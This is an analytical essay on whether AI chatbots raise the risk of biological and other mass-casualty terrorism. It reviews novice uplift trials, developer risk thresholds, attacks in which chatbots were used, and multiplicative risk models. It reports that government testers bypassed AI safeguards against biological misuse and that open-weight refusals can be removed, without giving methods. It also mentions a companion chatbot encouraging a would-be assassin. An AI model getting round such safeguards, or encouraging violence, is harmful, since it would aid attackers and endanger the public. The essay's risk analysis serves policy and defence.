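*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, but they could try as often as they liked.

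Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The difference is too small to suggest that AI made people worse, since two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing outside the body, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across four tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step.

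The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to choose the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. This fits the idea that text conveys tacit knowledge poorly. The organisers had also expected cell culture to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher or an AI system.

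### What can such an imprecise result rule out?

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 percent of novices would succeed with the internet alone, the central estimate for those with AI is about 14 percent. The interval runs from 7 to 26 percent, so AI might slightly lower the success rate, leave it unchanged or more than double it. The researchers estimated an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,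 so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance.

An effect much larger than 2.6 times looks unlikely for these novices, tasks and models. The result provides little evidence about experts or newer models. The trial also did not include obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, which are two difficult parts of a real project.

Even so, the result was lower than specialists had expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard the work was.

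One of the trial's organisers, writing for the research organisation METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. He also warns that the trial may understate what AI can do, because many participants may have been slow to learn to use it well. For example, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong. But participants who used AI more were no more successful at cell culture, so it isn't clear that more practice with the models would have helped.

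The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies released four new leading models during the trial. METR suggests repeating such trials about every six months, since the results of a single trial soon become out of date.

### Larger effects on written work

Trials on paper or on a computer have found larger effects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a government study in which non-experts wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those using only the internet.

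*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people without a biology background on eight sets of computer-based tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Some participants had experience in testing AI models or writing prompts, so they may have used the models better than most beginners would.

The table shows what these effects would mean if the internet group succeeded 10 percent of the time on every task. The 10 percent figure is invented, and the ranges come from each study's 95 percent interval.

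| Task | Reported effect of AI | Success rate or accuracy with AI, if 10% without |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a feasible protocol (UK AI Security Institute) | 4.7 times the odds | 34% (24–47%) |
| Computer-based biology tasks (*LLM Novice Uplift*) | 4.16 times the accuracy | 42% (26–69%) |
| Typical laboratory task (Hong and colleagues) | 1.42 times the success rate | 14% (7–26%) |

The studies used different participants, models and measures of success, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, a gap between written and practical work is plausible, because a novice can copy a good answer into a document but has to carry out a laboratory procedure by hand. A weapons project also requires more than a feasible protocol.

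More worryingly, the UK AI Security Institute reports from its own laboratory studies that novices with AI can succeed at hard practical tasks, and that those who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no figures for a group without AI, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI helped. The novices who interacted more may also have been more persistent, and so more likely to succeed anyway.

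Earlier trials were mostly small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise in which 15 teams planned biological attacks and AI made no significant difference. It also lists two laboratory tests with ten people or fewer. One found no evidence of uplift, and the other had results that favoured AI but was too small to be conclusive.

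The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. It cites the trial by Hong and colleagues, as well as work claiming that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Accurate guidance is necessary for uplift, but a novice might still fail to follow it.

Newer models have had less testing with novices. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared novices planning with the company's Beam model to novices planning with another model. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The trial involved no laboratory work, though the company says laboratory trials are under way. Because both groups used AI, this kind of trial can show whether one model helps more than another, but not how much either helps beyond an internet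 search.

### Would a real attacker get the same help?

The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Members of the public would normally face such safeguards when using the leading commercial models. But the UK AI Security Institute got around the safeguards of every system it tested. Its experts needed ten minutes to bypass one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

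Developers have less control over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Reflection AI reports that the open-weight model Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests in its tests, but the UK AI Security Institute warns that users can cheaply remove this kind of trained refusal. The institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025, so a determined group might only need to wait a few months for similar help.

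### What do the developers say?

AI companies also test their own models and publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, the lower one, for help with existing weapons, and CB-2 for help with new ones. According to the outside reviewers MCNAIR, a model would cross CB-2 if it let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a new weapon.

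In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, Anthropic treated a new model, Claude Opus 5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

The effect on less capable attackers may be smaller. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less powerful model released in June 2026, gave limited help to people who could not otherwise develop these weapons. Anthropic was less certain about its effect on people with relevant expertise. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the model might help a trained biologist more than a beginner.

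Anthropic's earlier tests of written plans support this concern. In a 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but none of their plans was fully viable. No public trial has measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory.

Anthropic assessed its own models. It chose the thresholds, designed most of the tests and interpreted the results. Because it sells the models, it has a commercial reason to understate the danger, although some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating it to make their products seem powerful. Treating a model as having reached CB-1 is a decision about how cautious to be, and it does not prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help.

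Outsiders can check only part of this work. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2, and noted that the assessment depended on labor-intensive tests that other researchers would find hard to repeat.

### Attackers who used chatbots

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, and the sheriff called this a "game-changer". OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available online and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

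OpenAI has an interest in saying that a search engine would have been enough, but it is probably right. Livelsberger was an experienced soldier, and the explosion killed nobody else. ChatGPT may have saved him some time. Police reconstructed his planning from his ChatGPT questions and notes he had left on his phone.

Federal investigators said the man who bombed the fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025 had also used an AI chat program to research explosives. The claim comes from the case against Daniel Park, whom prosecutors accused of supplying the bomber with materials. Park died in custody the month after the bombing, so no court tested the evidence against him. Investigators said the chat records dated from three days before Park came to stay with the bomber, which helped them work out the sequence of events.

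The AI system's contribution in Palm Springs is hard to separate from Park's. If the prosecutors were right, the bomber had materials from another person and a companion who shared his beliefs. He had also been interested in explosives for years. A chatbot might have corrected a misunderstanding or made him more confident, but no public evidence shows that he would have failed without it.

A chatbot can also influence an attacker without giving technical help. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. The Council of Europe cites the attempt as a case in which a chatbot encouraged a mentally unstable man. Chail had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion, and prosecutors used them as evidence of his intentions. A search engine would not have encouraged him in the same way, because it does not offer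 a relationship. But Chail already had the idea, and nobody can know whether he would have given it up without the chatbot.

An AI company can also find worrying chats months before an attack without reporting them to the police. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier because of violent content. Its staff considered telling the police but decided that the messages did not suggest a credible, imminent plan. The attacker used guns and had no known political motive, so the case provides no evidence about complex weapons.

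These cases are too few to show whether chatbots make attacks more likely or more deadly. Chatbot use is now common enough that many attackers would have a chat history even if AI had no effect on violence. If, hypothetically, 40 percent of young adults used chatbots, about 40 percent of attackers that age might too. The Council of Europe describes a similar problem with cryptocurrency, which investigators may find in a suspect's accounts simply because the suspect uses it in everyday life.

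Chatbot records may put plotters at a disadvantage. When someone asks a commercial chatbot about a weapon, the company can review the conversation, and a court can order the company to hand it over. A search history can also serve as evidence, but a conversation often reveals more about the person's intentions. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with a company, although police may still find one if they seize the computer.

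### What armed groups use AI for

Most known uses of AI by armed groups are for propaganda. According to the Council of Europe, generative AI lets them make material quickly in many styles and languages. After Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of the group circulated news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. Individual sympathisers use AI for similar purposes. Singapore's security service reported in 2025 that a teenage Islamic State supporter had used a chatbot to write a pledge of allegiance.

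Propaganda is an easy first use of AI for terrorist groups because they can check a poster by looking at it and replace a bad one with little effort. Translation helps a group that wants supporters in several countries, and small errors rarely matter. AI also takes over work that groups already do, so members don't have to change how the group operates.

There is much less evidence that groups use AI to develop weapons. In August 2025, the Council of Europe said concern about generative AI in terrorist operations was mainly about future use, but noted that attackers had already used 3D-printed weapons in several plots, helped by instructions developed in an online subculture.

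Propaganda probably makes up a smaller share of terrorist groups' AI use than the public evidence suggests, because groups publish propaganda and hide their weapons work. A technical conversation with an AI usually becomes public only if police seize a device, a company discloses it or a case reaches court. Groups that hold territory, such as those in the Sahel, are less likely to be exposed in these ways, so they could be using AI for technical advice without researchers knowing.

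## Which barriers would AI assistance leave standing?

AI advice would probably not make many more people want to commit mass murder, and it would not end armed groups' dependence on their supporters. It could weaken other barriers, including some that seem unrelated to knowledge. For example, many groups avoid complex weapons because they expect to fail, and better technical advice could change that expectation.

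### Six factors multiplied together

A simple way to combine the barriers is to write the expected number of successful attacks with complex weapons in a year as a product:

expected successes = *N* × *m* × *c* × *p* × *s* × *w*

Here *N* is the number of violent actors (including groups, cells and individuals), *m* is the share of them that wants mass casualties, and *c* is the share of those that chooses a complex weapon. For each project that begins, *p* is the chance that its makers can complete the weapon, *s* is the chance that they stay undiscovered, and *w* is the chance that the finished weapon works.

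Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100,000 violent actors. If 1 percent want mass casualties and 2 percent of those choose a complex weapon, 20 projects begin each year. If each project has a 5 percent chance of completion, a 30 percent chance of staying undiscovered and a 20 percent chance of the weapon working, the expected number of successes is 0.06 a year, or about one every 17 years.

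| Factor | Effect of AI advice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number of violent actors | Little or none | Technical answers don't create grievances, though a chatbot may encourage an unstable person |
| Share wanting mass casualties | Little or none | This depends on beliefs, aims and supporters |
| Share choosing a complex weapon | Indirect | Actors are more likely to try if they expect to succeed |
| Chance of completing it | Direct | Advice can explain steps and suggest what went wrong, but can't supply materials or practice |
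| Chance of staying undiscovered | Indirect | A project may need less time and fewer people, but questions to an AI system may leave a record |
| Chance that it works | Direct, but limited | Advice can correct mistakes, but the makers may be unable to test the result |

Because the factors multiply, a group that has no interest in mass killing adds nothing to the total, however good the technical advice it gets. Advice can at most double a chance of success that is already 50 percent, but it could raise a 1 percent chance many times over.

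### Barriers that come from a lack of know-how

Some barriers would remain even if a group had all the technical information it needed. It would still have to want mass casualties, keep its supporters and practise the physical work. Two other barriers, caution and the long period in which the group could be discovered, come partly from poor know-how and would weaken as that know-how improved.

In the earlier invented example, a complex attack became a better choice than a familiar one once the complex attack's chance of success passed about 11 percent. Advice that raised this chance from 2 to 8 percent would not change the group's decision, but a further rise to 12 percent would. Interest in complex weapons could therefore stay low for years while AI systems improved, and then grow quickly. Groups value success differently, so they would not all change their minds at once.

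If advice shortens a project, there is less time for it to be discovered. In the earlier example, halving a project's length raised its chance of staying undiscovered from 29 to 54 percent, a factor of about 1.8. The table adds this effect and a change in choice to the invented numbers above.

| What advice changes | Increase in risk | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 0.06 |
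| Completion rises from 5% to 20% | 4 times | 0.24 |
| Staying undiscovered also rises from 30% to 54% | About 7 times | 0.43 |
| Choice of a complex weapon also rises from 2% to 6% | About 22 times | 1.3 |

An analyst who measured only the effect on completion would conclude that the risk had quadrupled and miss most of the increase. The rise from 7 to 22 times depends entirely on how actors respond, which laboratory trials cannot measure.

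Many groups would probably not respond to AI assistance by adopting complex weapons. Those with political reasons to avoid chemical weapons, as the IRA probably had, would still avoid them. Others would have a reason to keep using familiar attacks if AI advice improved those too. Most of the increase in the use of complex weapons would therefore come from the small number of actors who want mass casualties and have no supporters to lose.

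Shorter projects could also matter because many groups don't last long. The Council of Europe points to newer research suggesting that around 50 percent of terrorist organisations last less than a year, rather than the 90 percent Rapoport estimated. A group that survives for 18 months could finish a one-year project but not a two-year one.

Organisational capacity depends only partly on expertise. The Council of Europe notes that money doesn't guarantee access to the expertise a group needs. An AI system could supply some of it, but the group would still need somewhere to work and leaders willing to listen to bad news. AI advice would also not change the incentives of groups in permissive places. The Council of Europe observes that these groups have more freedom to innovate but often less need to, because they can already get weapons and explosives easily.

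### Would AI separate ability from motive?

The formula multiplies averages, which can mislead if the people who want to kill are seldom able to make a complex weapon. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that this is now true. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and discipline.

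Amodei fears that AI will give a loner the abilities of an expert. He worries less about AI reciting facts than about it guiding an average person through a difficult process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer.

An invented example shows why the link between ability and motive matters. Suppose 300 people in a country of 300 million would release a deadly virus if they could, and 1 percent of the population has the skill to make one. If skill and motive were unrelated, about three people would have both. If skilled people were only a tenth as likely as the average person to have the motive, the expected number would be 0.3. If an AI system then gave everyone the skill, all 300 could act, which is a hundredfold increase in the first case and a thousandfold increase in the second. A negative link between skill and motive therefore lowers the risk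 today but makes the proportional increase from spreading the skill larger.

No AI system comes close to giving everybody this skill, and an attacker would still need materials and a place to work. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that people who could use AI in this way may not want to. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims and doesn't suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. It might also take months of patient work, which most disturbed people could not manage.

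Amodei thinks this is "very flimsy protection" because motives can change and a single attacker might be enough. He adds that ideological terrorists can be patient, citing the 11 September hijackers. But the hijackers had an organisation behind them and combined two familiar tactics, so they are weak evidence that patient terrorists will choose biological weapons. The Southport attacker, who had made ricin but used a knife, fits the objection better. Amodei would bet against an immediate attack once the means became widely available, but he thinks the risk is serious over several years and across millions of people.

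### An attempt to estimate the risk

Righetti (2025), of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, used a similar formula in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* to estimate the risk that an individual or very small group would start an epidemic. His model has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would become an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

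He estimated these separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. This partly avoids the problem with averages, because he could assume a different rate of attempts for the most skilled people.

Righetti then considered a hypothetical AI system that would let an additional 10 percent of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and would help attackers produce satisfactory plans. He estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, or from about once in 670 years to once in 100. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These death tolls are averages, and most years would have no deaths.

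His estimate includes a change in behaviour as well as ability. He assumed AI would double the share of people without biology doctorates who tried to make a virus, but would not change the share who were caught or stopped. A larger change in either share could alter the result considerably.

Righetti's estimate is also very uncertain. His 90 percent range for the annual chance with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, and its lower end equals his central estimate without AI. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work, and their median estimate was that AI would raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. Their agreement only modestly supports his estimate, because they were responding to his analysis and had little independent data. No public laboratory trial has shown an effect as large as the one he assumed.

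Focusing on individuals may also miss a larger danger. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson. They think people working on AI risk pay too much attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little to states and terrorist groups. AI may help trained scientists more than beginners, which would be consistent with their concern.

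### Is hands-on skill still decisive?

The strongest disagreement is about the chance of completing a weapon. The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. It contends that a language model can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed.

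One of Brent and McKelvey's examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. He is evidently Anders Behring Breivik, who attacked Oslo and the island of Utøya in July 2011. Brent and McKelvey also questioned three AI models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They report that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance, and conclude that AI could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

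By contrast, *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (2011) cites interviews with the group that made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, which suggested that repeating the experiment was slow and very challenging even for virologists who knew the method. The paper argues that successful technology also depends on tacit knowledge, chance, social circumstances and institutional memory.

Both accounts could be right, because accurate instructions can still be very hard to follow. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote, and their dialogues don't show how many novices could have carried out the work. In a later laboratory trial with novices, Hong and colleagues found no increase in the share who finished the core tasks.

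Breivik's case also gives their argument only limited support. It shows that a patient person can sometimes build a weapon without a teacher, but he built a bomb, and feedback in biological work is much slower and less clear. He also succeeded without modern AI. If written information was already enough for someone like him, AI would matter mainly for people with less patience or ability, and his success is little evidence about them. His bomb killed eight people, and he killed 69 more at Utøya, nearly all by shooting them.

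Amodei's view of the evidence is closer to Brent and McKelvey's. He writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thinks newer models without safeguards may be approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but not a biology degree, through the whole process. These are again a developer's judgements about its own models.

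Sceptics also argue that getting information is only one of many steps in an attack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with internet access. Newer trials have found large effects on written biology tasks, so that conclusion no longer describes what AI can do. But it is still true, as the paper also pointed out, that nobody has shown how much an attacker's chance of completing every later step increases with better planning. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that governments and companies keep secret much of the evidence about attackers and their technical difficulties.

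Automation could eventually reduce the need for hands-on practice by having machines do more of the handling. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes specialised biological AI tools as parts of increasingly automated workflows. But somebody has to own and maintain the machines, and a company that runs them for customers could check who those customers are and what they order.

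### Could AI replace a team?

An AI adviser could also reduce the number of people a project needs. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) uses a simple model to examine how this might change the balance between weak and powerful actors. In the model, an actor must succeed at every step in a chain, and the few powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step than the many weak ones.

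When an attack requires many steps, a successful one most likely comes from a powerful actor, even though there are far more weak ones. Weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for 10,000 weak actors, who have a 30 percent chance of succeeding at each step, and ten powerful actors, who have a 90 percent chance.

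| Number of steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 24 | 5.9 |

If the chain is cut from ten steps to five, weak actors succeed about 400 times as often, and powerful actors less than twice as often. An AI system that could take over whole steps, such as planning or diagnosing faults, would have this kind of effect. If it only made the easy steps easier, the effect would be much smaller, because one very difficult step can stop nearly everyone.

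A person working with an AI system avoids some of the teamwork and management problems that Ouagrham-Gormley describes, because there are no rival colleagues and no need to share secrets with recruits. But somebody still has to do the physical work, judge whether the advice is right and keep going after repeated failures. AI could more easily replace some of a team's specialists than its labour or discipline.

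### Refusals and monitoring as a new barrier

An AI provider can refuse to answer questions and can report suspicious ones, neither of which is possible with a textbook. Refusals reduce the help an attacker gets, and monitoring increases the chance of discovery.

Anthropic has used classifiers to block answers related to biological weapons since mid-2025. Amodei says the classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Only some other companies use similar systems, and he worries that competition will tempt companies to save money by removing them. He therefore thinks voluntary action may not be enough and governments may have to set requirements.

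Social media offers a precedent. At Islamic State's peak in 2014, its supporters ran more than 46,000 Twitter accounts, according to Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues. Companies later began using AI to find banned material, and suspending accounts reduced the amount of content and the number of followers. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues warned that supporters might move to a platform unwilling to remove their material. The Council of Europe reports that terrorists have typically responded to measures on large platforms by trying smaller ones.

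An open-weight model is the AI equivalent of an unwilling platform. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the three models in Brent and McKelvey's test, is open-weight, so its developer can't monitor private copies or take them back if a later test shows that the model is dangerous. Open models also help researchers and businesses, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes a continuing debate about whether these benefits justify the risks of releasing them.

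Suppose safeguards on commercial systems completely prevent the sevenfold increase in risk from the earlier example, but 30 percent of would-be attackers switch to an open model and get the full benefit. The overall risk would still almost triple (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 7.2 ≈ 2.9). The most determined attackers would probably be the most likely to switch, which would make the result worse. But open models may give less help than the best commercial ones, and some attackers would never realise they needed to switch.

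### What does past rarity show?

The rarity of successful attacks does not show that they will remain rare, because a series of failures gives only a rough limit on the chance of success. This would be true even if 40 groups had tried to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon and all had failed. The number is hypothetical, since nobody knows how many have tried.

| True chance of success per attempt | Chance that all 40 attempts fail |
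|---|---|
| 1% | 67% |
| 3% | 30% |
| 7% | 5% |
| 15% | 0.2% |

By the usual 95 percent standard, 40 failures and no successes would rule out only success rates above about 7 percent, or one success in 14 attempts. For *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 failures.

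This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Aum's repeated biological releases were not independent, because the same people kept using products that did not work. Counting each release as a separate attempt would make the record look more reassuring than it is. Almost all past attempts were also made without AI advice, so the record can't set a limit on the success rate with it.

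The Effective Altruism Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and argues that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. Others think bioterrorism is rare because few people want to use biological weapons.

Attack records alone can't settle how much AI assistance would increase the number of successful attacks. Two attempts with a 50 percent chance of success each would produce one expected success, and so would 100 attempts with a 1 percent chance each. Perfect advice could at most double the expected successes in the first case, but could multiply them by up to 100 in the second. The number of abandoned and foiled projects is therefore at least as informative as the number of attacks, but the 309 such projects in Binder's data include many kinds of CBRN weapon and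 many levels of ambition.

### How few attackers would be enough?

A sufficiently destructive weapon could do enormous harm even if very few people were willing to use it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. In reality, nuclear weapons require materials that are very hard to produce. He argues that if they had been this easy to make, some people would have used them out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen, and many cities would have been destroyed.

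Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade.

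The hypothesis covers several dangers, including weapons that reward states for striking first, but the one closest to terrorism is mass destruction becoming too easy. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much harm each attack does. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. Most cities would probably survive if the weapon were one small nuclear bomb, but if it were a biological agent that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

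In the invented example with 0.06 expected successes a year, the chance of at least one success in ten years is about 45 percent. The sevenfold increase raises it to about 99 percent, and halving the number of would-be attackers would then lower it only to 88 percent. So if one success would be catastrophic, having fewer would-be attackers is not enough unless there are almost none.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. For terrorism, the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that a sufficiently destructive weapon will become easy enough to make. Aum showed that the apocalyptic residual exists, but its biological programme failed even with money, staff and years of work.

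In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that he had seen no data showing small groups and individuals becoming able to do more harm. The stable average death toll of terrorist attacks is consistent with his point, although averages are a poor guide to extremely rare events. He also warned that focusing on extreme but very unlikely outcomes can lead to bad policy. This concern is serious because Bostrom thinks full protection against such weapons would require constant surveillance of everyone.

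Bostrom also suggests narrower, partial protections, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. Amodei supports a legal requirement to screen DNA orders, which did not exist in US federal law when he wrote in January 2026. These measures would apply to materials and equipment, which an attacker would still need no matter how good the technical advice became.
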